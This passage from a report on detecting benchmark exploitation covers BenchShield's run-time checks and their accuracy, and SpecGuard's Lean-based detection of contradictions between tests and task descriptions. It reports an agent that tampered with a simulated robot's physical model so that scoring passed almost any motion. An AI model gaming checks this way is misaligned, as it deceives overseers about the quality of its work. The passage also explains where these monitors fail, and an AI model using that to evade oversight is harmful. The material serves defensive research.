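These figures combine five attempts by each tool. A single attempt by BenchShield found 66% to 95% of the chains on average. The last column shows that BenchShield often identified the rules an exploit would break but not the exact route. The test counted only steps that Zheng and colleagues considered visible in the task's files, and it doesn't show how many false static alarms came with the correct ones.

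To test the checks made during a run, they used 144 runs of three kinds.

| Kind of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on a task where BenchShield found no weakness | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, on a task that allowed cheating | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a known exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

When BenchShield gave a verdict, it was right in 121 of 126 cases, or 96%. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict, it was right in 84%. It never marked an exploit as clean. In a separate test on 40 runs, a language model judged each run from the task, the agent's transcript and the result, without records from the host software. It was right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the records are valuable.

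The three false accusations came from 84 honest runs, a rate of 3.6%. If 1% of 10,000 runs contained an exploit, the same rates would produce about 83 correct accusations and 354 false ones.

The checks on recorded events need no language model and take less than two minutes per run. The full analysis also uses language-model reviewers and costs $5 to $10 per run, so applying it to every episode of a long training run would be expensive.

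Enforcing the rules in advance can take fewer resources. Zheng and colleagues estimated that scoring the agent's work in a separate environment would remove 82% to 95% of the weaknesses involving the first four rules. But none of the six protections they considered, including this one, helped with scoring programs that treat failures as successes.

### When the rules hold but the score is wrong

BenchShield's seventh condition is that the score must mean what the benchmark's designers intended. BenchShield can't enforce this condition, because no record of files and permissions shows what a result means. Instead, language-model reviewers examine selected evidence and attach their judgments to the run. They can flag a run but can't alter the record of events.

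In one case that closely resembles simulator exploitation, an agent had to write a program that generated walking, jumping and running motions for a simulated two-legged robot. The program tampered with the physical model used in scoring, so that almost any motion would pass. The agent had written only the requested file and a scratch file, so checking its actions against the six rules revealed no violation. A reviewer flagged the run after comparing the program with the purpose of the task. Monitoring a simple physical invariant, that the robot's masses during scoring match those in the original model, would probably have caught the tampering too.

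Fuzzing a scoring program with wrong answers can expose some mismatches between a score and its purpose. Another mismatch arises when a coding task's tests contradict its written description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for proofs of such contradictions before the agent starts. One language model translates the description into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without seeing the tests. A second translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. Lean then checks a proof that no program could satisfy both translations.

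On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the contradictions and proved up to 51.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly reported a contradiction in 6.0% of the original tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 proved contradictions by hand and judged 52 of the formal translations faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Lean had accepted all 60 proofs because it can check whether two formal statements conflict, but not whether either one matches the original task.
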